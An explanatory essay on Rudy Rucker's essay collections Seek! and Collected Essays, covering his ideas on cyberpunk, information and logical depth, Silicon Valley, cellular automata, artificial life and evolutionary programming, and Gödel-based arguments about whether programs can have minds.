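# Rudy Rucker's essays on computation, artificial life and machine minds in Seek! and Collected Essays

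## What are the two collections, and what do they say about cyberpunk and the computer industry?

Rudy Rucker (born 1946) is an American mathematician, science fiction writer and retired professor of computer science. He has written about two dozen novels and, since the early 1980s, essays on computers, programs that imitate living things, and whether a mind is a kind of computation. Most of the essays first appeared in magazines, some of them very small. He collected the essays in *Seek!* (1999) and the much larger *Collected Essays* (2012). Science fiction readers know him as one of the original cyberpunks, the writers who combined computer technology with the attitude of punk rock in the 1980s. He also taught and programmed in Silicon Valley while personal computers were spreading, and the essays draw on both this work and his fiction writing.

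### From Lynchburg to San Jose

Rucker came to computers late. He earned an undergraduate degree in mathematics at Swarthmore and then, according to Locus magazine's profile *Rudy Rucker* (2005), a doctorate at Rutgers, where he studied mathematical logic and set theory. By the mid-1980s he was living in Lynchburg, Virginia, with three children, growing debts and no job besides writing. A magazine assignment had sent him to interview researchers who worked on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. As Rucker tells it in *Collected Essays* (2012), they were having so much fun that he decided to become one of them.

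San Jose State University hired Rucker in 1986, and in his first semester he had to teach assembly language, which controls a processor almost instruction by instruction. He did not know that the "8088" in his textbook's title was an Intel chip. A colleague taught the same course in the hour before his, so Rucker sat in, wrote everything down, and repeated it to his own students.

From 1988 he also worked for Autodesk, a maker of computer-aided design software, under the title "Mathenaut". There he helped write CA Lab, a program for exploring cellular automata, and later joined a group building a virtual reality toolkit. The toolkit flopped, and Autodesk laid him off in the fall of 1992. He also wrote journalism for the psychedelic technology magazine *Mondo 2000*, the Australian magazine *21C*, *Asimov's Science Fiction*, and *Wired*. *Wired* commissioned three articles from him between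 1993 and 1995, but then its staff turned over and the new editors didn't know who he was.

### How the books fit together

*Collected Essays* combines the nonfiction from two earlier collections with what Rucker had written since. *Transreal!* (1991) also contained stories and poems. *Seek!* was a 364-page book of nonfiction only. Rucker's announcement, *Collected Essays, at Transreal Books*, gives the total as sixty articles, at twice the length of an ordinary book. The articles fall into seven parts: the art of writing, Silicon Valley, "weird screens" (graphical programs), futurology, the philosophy of computation, personal histories, and mentors. *Seek!* also reprinted thirty-seven of Rucker's answers to interviewers, as he notes in *All the Interviews* (2019), but *Collected Essays* has no such section.

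A note after each essay records when he wrote it and where it first came out.

| Essay | Written | First published | In *Seek!* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Is Cyberpunk? | 1985 | *REM*, 1986 | Yes |
| Welcome to Silicon Valley | 1988 | *Science Fiction Eye*, 1988 | Yes |
| Robot Obstetric Wards | 1994 | *Wired*, 1994 | Yes |
| Hacking Code | 1995 | *The Happy Mutant Handbook*, 1995 | Yes |
| A Brief History of Computers | 1996 | *Seek!*, 1999 | Yes |
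| Cyberpunk Lives! | 1998 | *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, 1998 | Yes |
| Games, Intelligence, Enlightenment | 2001 | *Collected Essays*, 2012 | No |
| Gnarly SF | 2012, from talks given since 2003 | *Collected Essays*, 2012 | No |

The essays' dates matter because Rucker's vocabulary changed. In the 1980s he judged both novels and computer programs by their "information". By the 2000s he used the word "gnarl" instead, meaning behavior that has structure but is still hard to predict. The older essays show how he moved from one term to the other.

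### A measure for good fiction

In 1985 Rucker sat on a panel called "Cyberpunk" at the national science fiction convention in Austin, Texas. William Gibson, whose novel *Neuromancer* had made people care about the subject, was camping in Canada. The audience became so hostile that two of the panelists walked out. Rucker wrote "What Is Cyberpunk?" to defend the movement. He connected the two halves of the word by arguing that punk is fast and dense, so it carries a lot of information, and that "cyber" is about information.

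Rucker starts from Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs researcher who founded information theory. The answer to one yes-or-no question carries one bit, and *n* answers distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so a game of Twenty Questions can in principle single out one thing among 2²⁰, about a million. Rucker gives Shannon's estimate for written English as seven bits per word. This means a good guesser will need about seven questions to recover a word cut from a page, as though choosing among 128 equally likely candidates. He suggests the figure might drop to three or four bits in a bad genre novel, or eight to sixteen candidates, but he doesn't measure any actual novel.

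Rucker then turns to a refinement by the mathematicians Gregory Chaitin and Andrei Kolmogorov, who define the algorithmic complexity of a pattern as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. He likes this definition because it gives the pattern a number that doesn't depend on who is reading. If a novel about cats in outer space bores him, he argues, the cause may be the book's low complexity rather than his feelings about cats, which would make its dullness an "objective fact".

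That claim is too strong, even setting literary questions aside. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length by at most roughly the size of a translator between the two, but for a text as short as a novel that difference can still matter. The same theory also includes a theorem that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every pattern, so nobody could settle an argument about the space cats by computing the answer.

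A reader of the magazine found a worse problem. If complexity is the measure of value, a phone book beats a novel, since its names and numbers follow no rule and no short program can print them. Rucker conceded the point in a postscript and changed his measure to logical depth, an idea of the physicist Charles Bennett. The depth of a message is the amount of computation needed to produce it from its shortest program. (Bennett's full definition also admits programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that a saving of a few symbols cannot make a shallow message look deep.)

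The postscript uses three examples to explain complexity and depth. The first, which Rucker calls a crystal, is a string of a million A's. A tiny program can print it, so its complexity is low. The second, a gas, is a million random letters. Its complexity is high because its program has to contain the whole string. Both programs finish in about a million steps and do nothing more than print letters, so both strings are shallow. The third example is an oak tree. Its complexity is low because the DNA in the acorn is a fairly compact program, but that program has to run through decades of biochemical steps to produce a mature oak, so the tree is deep. Rucker considers this combination of low complexity and great depth characteristic of living things and good books. He thinks *Neuromancer* has it because Gibson started with stock ideas and kept thinking about them until they became elaborate.

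This rules out the phone book, but it does not make depth a measure of literary worth, since the digits produced by any sufficiently long and difficult calculation are also deep and no more fun to read. Rucker's musical example is also wrong. He says that a garage band that practices "Louie, Louie" every Friday for a year ends up with a deep version, whereas a note-for-note copy of the Kingsmen's recording is shallow because it derives quickly from the original. On Bennett's definition, an exact copy is as deep as the original, because depth is the time the shortest program takes to produce the work, and that program does not start with the finished recording. Rucker is thinking of the labor that went into a work, which is a fact about its history. He partly sees this when he admits that he seems to be saying only that good books read as if they had been rewritten many times.

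Rucker kept using the idea after he stopped using the literary theory. Crystal, gas and oak correspond to what his later essays call the predictable, the random and the gnarly. He later described cellular automata, and eventually minds, in the same way, as short rules that have to run for a long time to show what they contain.

His later remarks on cyberpunk are looser. In "Cyberpunk Lives!", a review of three 1996 novels by Gibson, Bruce Sterling and John Shirley, he identifies three common themes: the fusion of humans with machines, the wish for union with a higher consciousness, and close attention to the media. But he concludes that what the books really share is style. Elsewhere he calls the genre a way of looking at the present, in which the "brain plug" that wires a character's head into a computer stands for a person at a keyboard. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Rucker, Rudy* doubts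 that he belongs in the movement, because cyberpunk writers describe what it is like to live in a computerized world, while Rucker wants to understand how such a world works. The essays support this distinction. Rucker answers a hostile audience with algorithmic complexity, which few of his colleagues would be likely to do.

### What he saw in Silicon Valley

Rucker's first novel, written in 1976, also has brain plugs, but they connect people to one huge machine in a government building. He recalls that he feared and hated computers at the time and hadn't thought that they might connect to each other. The industry essays describe how he got over his fear and hatred.

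In "Welcome to Silicon Valley" (1988), Rucker writes as a new enthusiast for computing. At a hackers' conference he stayed up all night showing people his cellular automata. He uses "hacker" in the old sense of someone who loves doing things with computers, and he resented the newspapers for using it to mean criminals. At a meeting of chip designers, one man poured liquid nitrogen into a reflecting pool, and another had filled the glove compartment of his Corvette with chips to run an electronic lock. Rucker felt that he had joined what he called "The Great Work". But the essay ends with a mass killing. A man who used to argue with the teacher in that borrowed assembly language class had gone back to a company that fired him and shot seven people dead. One of Rucker's own students survived by hiding behind the big computer. The newspapers could find nothing to say about four of the victims,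 and Rucker imagines that they had drifted west for the money and knew nobody.

"Hacking Code" (1995) describes the work of programming. Rucker compares a program to a cathedral of toothpicks that vanishes if one toothpick is out of place, so the programmer has to search for the mistake without being able to see it. The reward is a view of other realities, and he recalls a hacker who compared his computer to Leeuwenhoek's early microscope. Rucker also treats the computer as a model of nature, because he thinks physics may be one simple program that runs everywhere at once and takes its last output as its next input. He presents this as something hacking teaches, but beautiful patterns on a screen show only that simple rules can produce intricate results, not that the universe runs on a simple rule.

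In 1994, after many phone calls, Rucker visited chip fabrication plants, or "fabs", for *Wired*, first at AMD and then at Intel. A silicon wafer enters a fab worth $200 and leaves worth $30,000 or more, carrying around a hundred processors. The plant builds up about twenty layers on the wafer over up to twelve weeks, repeating much the same steps for each. Machines bake on a film of silicon dioxide and coat it with a light-sensitive gel. A projector called a stepper projects the image of a circuit onto the wafer about a hundred times, shifting it slightly after each exposure. Developer washes away the exposed gel, a blast of ions etches the bare areas, acid strips off the remaining gel, and metals or trace elements are added to the etched areas.

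One speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the air in a clean room has only one particle larger than a micron per cubic foot, compared with a few hundred thousand in a restaurant. People are the main source of dirt, so workers wear hoods, masks and two pairs of gloves during their twelve-hour shifts. A technician at AMD started at about $24,000 a year, and most of the workers were Asian or Hispanic. After one tour, Rucker did not want to turn on a computer for several days.

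Rucker had gone into the chip plant hoping to see robots giving birth to robots, and was pleased to find a small mechanical arm dipping chips in acid. Most of the work he describes was done by people in shifts, and he says full automation was out of reach while the process kept changing. He closes by arguing that no one could have designed such a plant from scratch, because each had evolved from simpler ones, and he suggests that the next great species on Earth may arise the same way. This is the first time in his journalism on the chip industry that he makes an argument he makes at length about software, that evolution can produce things no one could design.

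### Moloch and the hackers

"A Brief History of Computers" (1996) gives the background, from the abacus to the Web. Rucker conveys well how odd the early machines were. The Cambridge computer EDSAC, which began running in 1949, stored data as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury. A pulse took about a thousandth of a second to travel the length of a one-meter tube, so if each pulse lasted a millionth of a second, the tube could hold a thousand bits. Circuits at the far end amplified the pulses and sent them around again.

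The essay traces a change in who owned computers. The first calculation on ENIAC, the American army's electronic computer, tested whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Through the 1950s and 1960s, companies and governments owned the machines, and a programmer handed over a stack of punch cards and waited for a printout. Rucker calls this world Moloch, after the god "whose mind is pure machinery" in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He contrasts it with the students at MIT who, from 1961, could sit down at a smaller computer called the PDP-1, type something in, and get an answer at once. They used it to write the video game *Spacewar*.

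Rucker takes the hackers' creed from *Hackers* (1984), a book by the journalist Steven Levy. According to the creed, access to computers should be unlimited and information should be free. People should mistrust authority and judge hackers by the quality of their hacking, not by their degrees, age, race or position. People can create art and beauty with computers, and computers can change your life for the better. Rucker thinks the personal computer made this once eccentric doctrine common.

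Rucker's own facts don't fit the contrast neatly. By his account, someone had already written a game for EDSAC, and the electronics firms around Silicon Valley's early hobbyists did good business with military contractors. The free spirits also depended on chips from places like the AMD fab. The change he describes was real, but it was a change in who could use computers, and much of Moloch remained.

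Rucker also had doubts about computers. The history ends at the Santa Cruz boardwalk, where he and his son rode an old wooden roller coaster and then a virtual one, a windowless van that bucked on hydraulic legs while a screen on its front wall showed the track. He found the virtual ride inadequate and manipulative, and concludes that "computers will always be second best" to reality. One bad ride in 1996 isn't enough evidence for "always", but he had better grounds. At Autodesk he spent over a year programming a virtual school of flying polyhedra, and he doubts that he got more than five minutes fully immersed in it, because the equipment so rarely all worked at once. In a 1993 article on the computer-generated dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park*, he gives a general reason: the world has been running an enormous parallel computation for billions of years, and our machines have yet to catch up.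 This explains the gap as a difference in resources, which is an odd reason to call it permanent, since someone who believes that nature computes has less reason than most to think that a computer could never match it.

### How reviewers took *Seek!*

Reviewers liked *Seek! Selected Nonfiction*. Rudi Dornemann, reviewing it for Rain Taxi in 1999, found it "diverse to the verge of scattershot" but held together by Rucker's enthusiasm. Dornemann also credited Rucker with a firm command of his subjects and thought the odd digressions threw new light on them. New Scientist called the contents "a brilliant bunch", but that passage is quoted on Tor Publishing Group's page for Rucker's novel *As Above, So Below*, which would probably leave out any reservations in the review.

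Etelka Lehoczky made the serious complaint in her Salon review of *Seek!* (1999). She enjoyed the autobiographical pieces, with their drugs, mountain hikes and drunken quarrel with a neighbor from the Moral Majority, and she welcomed the book's bad-boy spirit as a relief from the greed of the late-1990s technology business. Then she quoted the passage about the space cats and invited her fellow humanists to jeer, calling it "a blueprint for self-satisfied sterility". Her quotation ends before Rucker gets to logical depth, so she was attacking a measure he had already given up. Her underlying charge still holds, because he had replaced one formula for literary value with another. Lehoczky called the attitude scientific arrogance, and suspected that inventing a new kind of science fiction had required some of it.

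## How do cellular automata and artificial life work, and why did Rucker expect them to produce intelligence?

Rucker wrote two software manuals that explain how to run cellular automata and artificial life programs, and in both he expected such programs to lead to intelligent machines. Artificial life, or A-life, is the study of man-made systems, mostly programs, that behave as if they were alive. He wrote "Cellular Automata" in 1989 for CA Lab, which was mostly coded by John Walker, a founder of Autodesk. He wrote "Life and Artificial Life" in 1992 for Boppers, a program in which simulated creatures compete and breed. When Autodesk laid him off, it let him keep the Boppers code, which he published as *Artificial Life Lab*.

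### One rule for every cell

Rucker defines a cellular automaton by three properties. It is parallel, meaning all the cells update at once. (An ordinary processor handles one cell at a time, so the program computes every new value before updating the grid.) It is local, because a cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its nearest neighbors. It is homogeneous, because every cell follows the same rule.

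Rule 30 is a good one to work by hand. It uses a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and each new row goes below the last. The new value of a cell is

left XOR (center OR right)

where OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Start with a single 1 among endless 0s. The cell just left of it has the neighborhood 0, 0, 1, so its new value is 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. The middle cell becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1, and the cell on the right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. All other cells stay 0. In the next row the middle cell has 1s all around it and becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. The first four rows are:

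```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The rule's name comes from its outputs. Listed for the neighborhoods 111 down to 000, they are 00011110, the binary form of 30. Three cells can form eight neighborhoods, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules of this kind.

The left side of the growing triangle settles into stripes, but the middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that the column does not become periodic in its first billion steps. He offered money for proofs answering three questions about it, including whether it ever starts to repeat and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least *n* steps of work. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an explanatory website. Mathematicians have excluded only simple cases. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace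 in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that stays at one value forever.

### From von Neumann to Wolfram

Cellular automata grew out of a question the mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s about whether a robot could build another robot as complicated as itself. He imagined an automaton in a reservoir of floating parts, which it assembles into copies of itself. In his solution, the automaton follows a blueprint to build the new body, then copies the blueprint and gives the copy to the child, so the child can reproduce too. Rucker points out that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

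The floating parts made the proof difficult. Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's colleague at Los Alamos, suggested replacing the reservoir with a grid whose cells hold numbers representing parts. By 1952 von Neumann had described a self-reproducing pattern in a grid with 29 possible states per cell, though he never published it.

The British mathematician John Conway used only two states in his game Life. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and an empty cell comes alive if exactly three are. In *Scientific American* in 1970, Conway offered $50 to anyone who could settle whether a pattern could grow forever. William Gosper and five other hackers at MIT won the prize within about a month by finding a "glider gun", which keeps firing small patterns called gliders that move away across the grid. Gliders can carry signals, and their collisions can act as logic gates.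 Conway used such patterns to prove that Life is capable of universal computation, meaning that with a suitable starting pattern it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

Edward Fredkin at MIT went much further and argued that the physical world is a huge cellular automaton. Stephen Wolfram suggested more cautiously in a 1984 article that many physical processes only seem random and are really deterministic computations too convoluted to compress. Rucker's interviews with the researchers grew out of this article.

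### Growing a mind from the bottom up

Rucker argued that cellular automata could lead to intelligence because human thought depends on chemistry, and chemistry on physics, which is parallel, local and homogeneous like a cellular automaton. He concluded that a cellular automaton could be rich enough to contain a living world. Artificial intelligence research worked from the top down, writing out the rules of clever behavior. Rucker wanted to use both this approach and cellular automata. He wrote, "If AI is the surfer, CA is the sea," because he thought that intelligence needed a lively medium to grow in.

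Rucker preferred searching for rules to designing them because, in practice, the best way to learn what a cellular automaton will do in a hundred steps is to run it for a hundred steps. A programmer therefore can't work backward from the desired behavior to the rule. He suggests trying several million random rules and keeping whichever does the job best.

Universal computation supports this argument less than it seems to. Life can run an intelligent program if one exists, but so can an ordinary desktop computer with enough memory, and the theorem does not show how to find that program. Several million tries is also very few compared with the number of possible rules. A two-state rule that reads a cell and its eight neighbors must give an output for each of 2⁹ = 512 neighborhoods, so there are 2⁵¹² such rules, a number with 155 digits. Blind sampling will never cover them, so something has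 to steer the search, and Rucker expected evolution to do it.

Rucker expresses no such doubts in the CA Lab manual. He calls for thousands of new workers to help accomplish humanity's "manifest destiny", "to pass the torch of life and intelligence on to the computer". He also predicts that many readers will see live robots on the moon, and that nobody will be able to watch an hour of television without seeing a cellular automaton. In a later note he admits that his tone "goes a little over the top". His claims about image processing were better founded, since programs already used a local averaging rule called convolution to clean up pictures. Neural networks that recognize images later used the same operation, with numbers learned from examples.

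### Gnarl, sex and death

"Life and Artificial Life" describes how to steer the search. Rucker wants three things from an artificial creature: gnarl, sex and death.

Rucker takes the word "gnarl" from surfers' slang for complicated waves and uses it for behavior between order and randomness. Still water has no disorder, smooth ripples have a little, eddies are gnarly, and a seething torrent is nearly random. The corresponding states of matter are vacuum, crystal, liquid and gas. As a rule of thumb, he says an artificial life program should produce output that looks gnarly. He offers no way to measure gnarl, so the person watching the screen has to judge it by eye.

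Rucker uses "sex" to mean everything to do with genes. A creature's genome is the code from which it grows, here a string of bits, and its phenome (biologists usually say "phenotype") is the resulting body and behavior. Rucker makes some mistakes in biology, at one point describing DNA as chains of protein. Death makes room for improvement. If nothing had died since the dinosaurs, he reasons, dinosaurs would cover the Earth many hundreds of meters deep, and our ancestors could never have emerged.

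Together these make an algorithm:

1. Fill a fixed number of memory slots with genomes.
2. Run each genome as a program, so that its phenome appears on the screen and competes with the others.
3. Score every creature with a fitness function. Rucker usually rewarded creatures for finding food, avoiding predators and getting near prey.
4. Erase the least successful genomes and copy the most successful into the empty slots.
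5. Mate and mutate the genomes, then go back to step 2.

Mating works by crossover. Cutting the genomes 11110000 and 00001111 after the third bit gives 111|10000 and 000|01111, and swapping the tails produces two children, 11101111 and 00010000. In nature only one combination usually goes into an offspring, but Rucker often kept both and let them replace their parents.

Crossover only rearranges bits the parents already have. If every creature in the population has a 0 in the fifth place, mating can't put a 1 there. Small populations quickly end up with identical genomes, and then the children are identical too. So Rucker adds mutation, which flips a bit, and transposition, which swaps two stretches of a genome. He also uses "zapping", which scrambles one creature's genome completely. Zapping would kill almost any real animal, but it doesn't harm a program.

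What evolves depends on the fitness function. Rucker describes an experiment in which biochemists let RNA molecules copy themselves in a beaker, poured out the liquid, kept whatever stuck to the glass, and repeated this. They ended up with RNA that was very good at sticking to glass. In nature the only test is whether a creature reproduces before it dies, but in most of Rucker's programs the programmer has to decide what counts as success.

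### Robots that nobody could design

Rucker had already imagined robots using the algorithm in his novel *Software*, where robots on the moon compete for parts and pair up to build children with pieces of both parents' programs. He calls these robots boppers and named his program after them. Real robots in 1992 disappointed him. He describes a typical one as a wheeled can full of motors, cameras and microprocessors, whose builder hopes it will settle into some interesting behavior.

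Rucker liked the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT, who abandoned the idea of a single central brain. In Brooks's "subsumption architecture", as Rucker explains it, each device has its own processor. Each leg of a robot ant can make walking motions on its own, and the legs exchange signals to get into step. Rucker leaves out the layers of control that give the architecture its name. A higher layer, such as exploring, can override a lower one, such as avoiding obstacles.

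Even so, Rucker calls designing a robot an intractable problem. The parts interact in ways that nobody can predict, so the builder has to try each arrangement. Ten parts with ten settings each allow ten billion arrangements, and the builder may be changing the hardware and the software at the same time. His answer, which he used in the novel *The Hacker and the Ants*, was to breed robots in virtual reality. A programmer could test hundreds of designs in a computer model of a house and build only the best one. Engineers now routinely train robots in simulation to reduce costs, as Rucker proposed, although they more often adjust a neural network by trial and error than breed a population. Rucker doesn't discuss the problem that a robot can learn to rely on quirks of the simulator that don't exist in the real world.

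Rucker sorts the neighboring fields by two questions, who controls the body and whether the body is real.

| | Simulated body | Physical body |
|---|---|---|
| **A program in control** | Artificial life | Robotics |
| **A person in control** | Virtual reality | Telerobotics |

Rucker expected telerobotics, the remote control of machines, to matter much more than autonomous robots in the coming decades, because people "want amplifications of themselves more than they want servants". He was partly right. Surgeons operate through remote-controlled arms, and the camera drone closely matches the costly toy for exploring and snooping that he had in mind. But tens of millions of households have bought robot vacuum cleaners, which need no driver, many of them from iRobot, a company that Brooks helped to found. Rucker was most accurate when he added that a telerobot would have to manage its own fine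 movements, since nobody wants to operate each leg. A drone that keeps itself level while its pilot steers does this, so it belongs in two boxes of his table.

### Why simulated evolution stalls

The larger forecast, that artificial life would lead to intelligence, needs evolution to keep producing new things for a very long time, but in the simulations it stopped. The best-known were Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, and its successor Avida. In both, programs copy themselves and compete for a computer's resources. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, they produced a rich variety of organisms at first, "yet ultimately peter out". This is hard to blame on the programmer's fitness function, because Tierra did not have one of Rucker's kind. Its creatures only had to reproduce before they died, as in nature.

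Artificial life researchers accepted the criticism and made it a research program. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), the field named open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that never stops producing new things, as one of its grand challenges in 2000. Workshops followed, and *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) introduced a second special journal issue and sorted the work into categories. Researchers also proposed conditions that the early worlds may have lacked. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists large spaces of possible states, ecological interactions and hierarchical organization, but adds that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau. Researchers don't fully agree on what open-ended evolution is, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*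 (2025) notes, and without a definition it is hard to see how anyone could show that they had achieved it.

Another reply is that people had been choosing the worlds badly. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) blame the field's reliance on hunches. Rucker had seen this method at Princeton, where he watched patterns with Wolfram and remarked that the way to do science was to write down the numbers of the ones you like. Kumar and colleagues instead use a neural network trained on images and their captions. Their program runs a simulated world, uses the network to turn its frames into lists of numbers, and measures how closely each frame resembles the most similar earlier one. It then searches for worlds whose frames keep looking new. The method found unfamiliar creatures in several kinds of simulation, and cellular automata that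 the researchers consider open-ended in the way Life is.

This is close to an automatic detector of gnarl, but it measures whether a network standing in for a human viewer would classify a picture as new. A world can pass that test even if nothing in it competes, adapts or becomes more intelligent.

### Breeding programs with a language model

Rucker's algorithm has had more success at a narrower job, writing programs to solve a stated problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and improves it in a loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, acts as the fitness function. AlphaEvolve differs from Rucker's approach mainly in its mutations. Rucker flipped random bits, while AlphaEvolve uses a language model that reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions,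 so the changes draw on a great deal of human code. The system has discovered new mathematical constructions.

Evolution's share of the credit is less clear. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with a method that has almost no selection. A language model writes a batch of programs, the researchers show it a random sample of those that ran without crashing, and it writes another batch. The researchers look at the scores only at the end. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact tally means little, but ShinkaEvolve should have won easily if selection were the main reason such systems succeed.

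How a problem was stated mattered more than which method was used. On one problem, where a lower number is better, every method improved the known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers, rather than the evolving programs, then restated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, and every method reached 0.3482.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. When the researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers with a standard method, they equaled or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to help. So these systems do sometimes invent,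 but much of the apparent evolution late in a run is tuning.

### The sea as a training ground

The leading AI systems today are neural networks, which did not evolve in a cellular automaton. Training improves them by calculating which small change to each of billions of numbers would reduce the error. This is much more efficient than flipping bits and selecting the survivors. Rucker was right that search would replace design, since no engineer specifies those numbers. In 1989 he even named neural nets, along with chaos theory and fractals, as a likely bridge between the top-down and bottom-up approaches. But he expected the raw material to be a grid of constantly changing cells, whereas today's systems are trained mostly on human writing.

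In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict individual cellular automata from the family that includes Rule 30. They then froze the models' inner layers and retrained only the input and output layers on visual puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on complex rules generally did better than models trained on uniform or repetitive ones, but some of the most chaotic rules gave poor results on the harder tasks. The researchers describe a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, which is where Rucker placed gnarl. Their evidence that too much order hurts performance is stronger than their evidence that too much chaos does, because chaotic rules as a group still gave better results than simple ones.

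Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried the idea on larger models. They generated grids of 144 cells, used a random neural network as the rule for each grid, and discarded the sequences that a standard file compressor could shrink to less than half their size. They trained a model to predict these grids, then trained it on ordinary text. The preliminary training made the model up to 6 percent better at predicting text, by the usual measure, and it reached the level of a model without this training up to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on the grids also helped more than training first on ten times as much ordinary text. Simpler automata worked best for computer code, and more complex ones worked best for mathematics and web pages. On a test of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed at each, the score rose only from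 36.6 to 37.9 percent, and the models still needed billions of words and symbols of human text after the preliminary training.

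## Did Rucker think that a computer program could have a mind?

Yes, for most of his career, although he started out hoping to prove the opposite. He described the change in "Can Robots See God?", a short piece he wrote in 2007 for the website Edge, which had asked a group of scientists and writers "What have you changed your mind about, and why?" As a student of mathematical logic in the 1970s, he had believed that someone could construct a convincing argument that no program can fully emulate a human mind. Nobody had quite gotten the argument right, and he hoped to fix it. He was motivated by a gut feeling that machines would lack certain inner qualities, such as people's ability to reflect on themselves without end ("I know that I know that I know") and the mystical experiences some people have. Three decades later he felt confident that a fairly simple setup would in time evolve programs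 that write books, discuss philosophy and even fall in love.

### The argument he hoped to repair

The argument starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel Prove that We Are Not Machines?*, calls Gödel's work the most famous example of mathematics with deep philosophical consequences. Rucker (1982), in *Infinity and the Mind*, explains the theorems with a machine that prints statements about whole numbers. The machine has a finite description, starts from axioms, and applies mechanical rules to print everything that follows from them. It is assumed to handle ordinary arithmetic and to be consistent, meaning it never prints both a statement and its negation.

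Gödel showed how to write a sentence about whole numbers, usually called G, that amounts to "this machine will never print this sentence". If the machine did print G, a finite calculation would confirm that it had. The machine can do that calculation, so it would also print the negation of G, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent machine therefore never prints G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

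The second theorem comes from formalizing this reasoning inside the machine. The machine can prove "if this machine is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, but we have just seen that it can't. So a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this rules out mechanical minds. If someone shows him a machine that supposedly equals his mind, Lucas argues, he can see that its sentence G is true, although the machine can't prove it. He concludes that he isn't that machine, or any other. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work.

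### Why it fails

To see that G is true, Lucas must know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and Rucker, in his preface to the 2005 edition, calls it the best counterargument.

No program can correctly sort all machines into consistent and inconsistent ones. An inconsistent machine will eventually print a contradiction, but if we haven't seen one yet, we can't conclude that the machine is consistent, however long we have waited. Rucker points out that we are in the same position with each other. You can share a house with someone for fifteen years, confident that they make sense, and then one day they start saying completely insane things.

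In the Edge piece, Rucker says there is "absolutely no way" to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, which is too strong. Logicians have proved particular systems consistent, including ordinary arithmetic in 1936, by assuming principles that go beyond those systems. But nobody has such a proof for anything as intricate as a brain.

Lucas replied that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency, because in standard logic an inconsistent machine will prove anything, even that 0 equals 1. But a machine can be consistent without anyone knowing it, and a person can think the brain is such a machine without claiming to know that it is consistent. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that their own settled methods are sound, but the history of logic gives reason for doubt. Gottlob Frege built a system on axioms that he thought were truths of logic,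 and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem does limit what a mechanical mind could know about itself, because a consistent one can't prove both which machine it is and that this machine is consistent.

### When he changed his mind

In the Edge piece, Rucker says he had never touched a computer when he believed the argument, and that he changed his mind as he became a Silicon Valley computer scientist. His earlier writing doesn't support this chronology. In "Kurt Gödel", an essay written in 1981, he recalls telephoning Gödel in March 1977. By then Rucker already thought that if a machine could mimic all our behavior, internal and external, it would need nothing more than to exist. In 1982, four years before San Jose State hired him, *Infinity and the Mind* argued that robots left to breed on the moon might come to equal human mathematicians.

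Computer science did change his reply to Lucas. A program is a string of symbols, so a single whole number can encode it. In 1982 Rucker argued that no person could name the number for a humanlike program in a lifetime. He reasoned that someone who can't specify the machine can't state that it is consistent, and so can't make Lucas's argument about it. In the 1995 preface he called his treatment of the question "definitive". In 2002 he realized through conversations with the philosophers Leon Horsten and Mark van Atten in Leuven that it was wrong.

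The counterexample uses Rucker's method of breeding programs. He imagines a "mind recipe" that seeds a random number generator with 1946 (the year of his birth), creates a million random programs, and evolves them for a billion generations, testing them with games and with quizzes on specified books and movies. The winner might be a neural network with 100 trillion numerical weights, too many for anyone to survey. But the recipe is short and picks out exactly one program, so it names that program's number. It picks out only one because a computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed formula, such as Rule 30. The moon robots of 1982, by contrast, got their mutations from cosmic rays, which no recipe could reproduce.

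Rucker had assumed that a program too complicated to understand must also be too complicated to specify. But a humanlike program might resemble the oak tree in his theory of fiction, which has a short description but takes an enormous amount of computation to grow. Putnam's reply holds whether or not the program can be specified, because someone could specify a machine without knowing that it is consistent.

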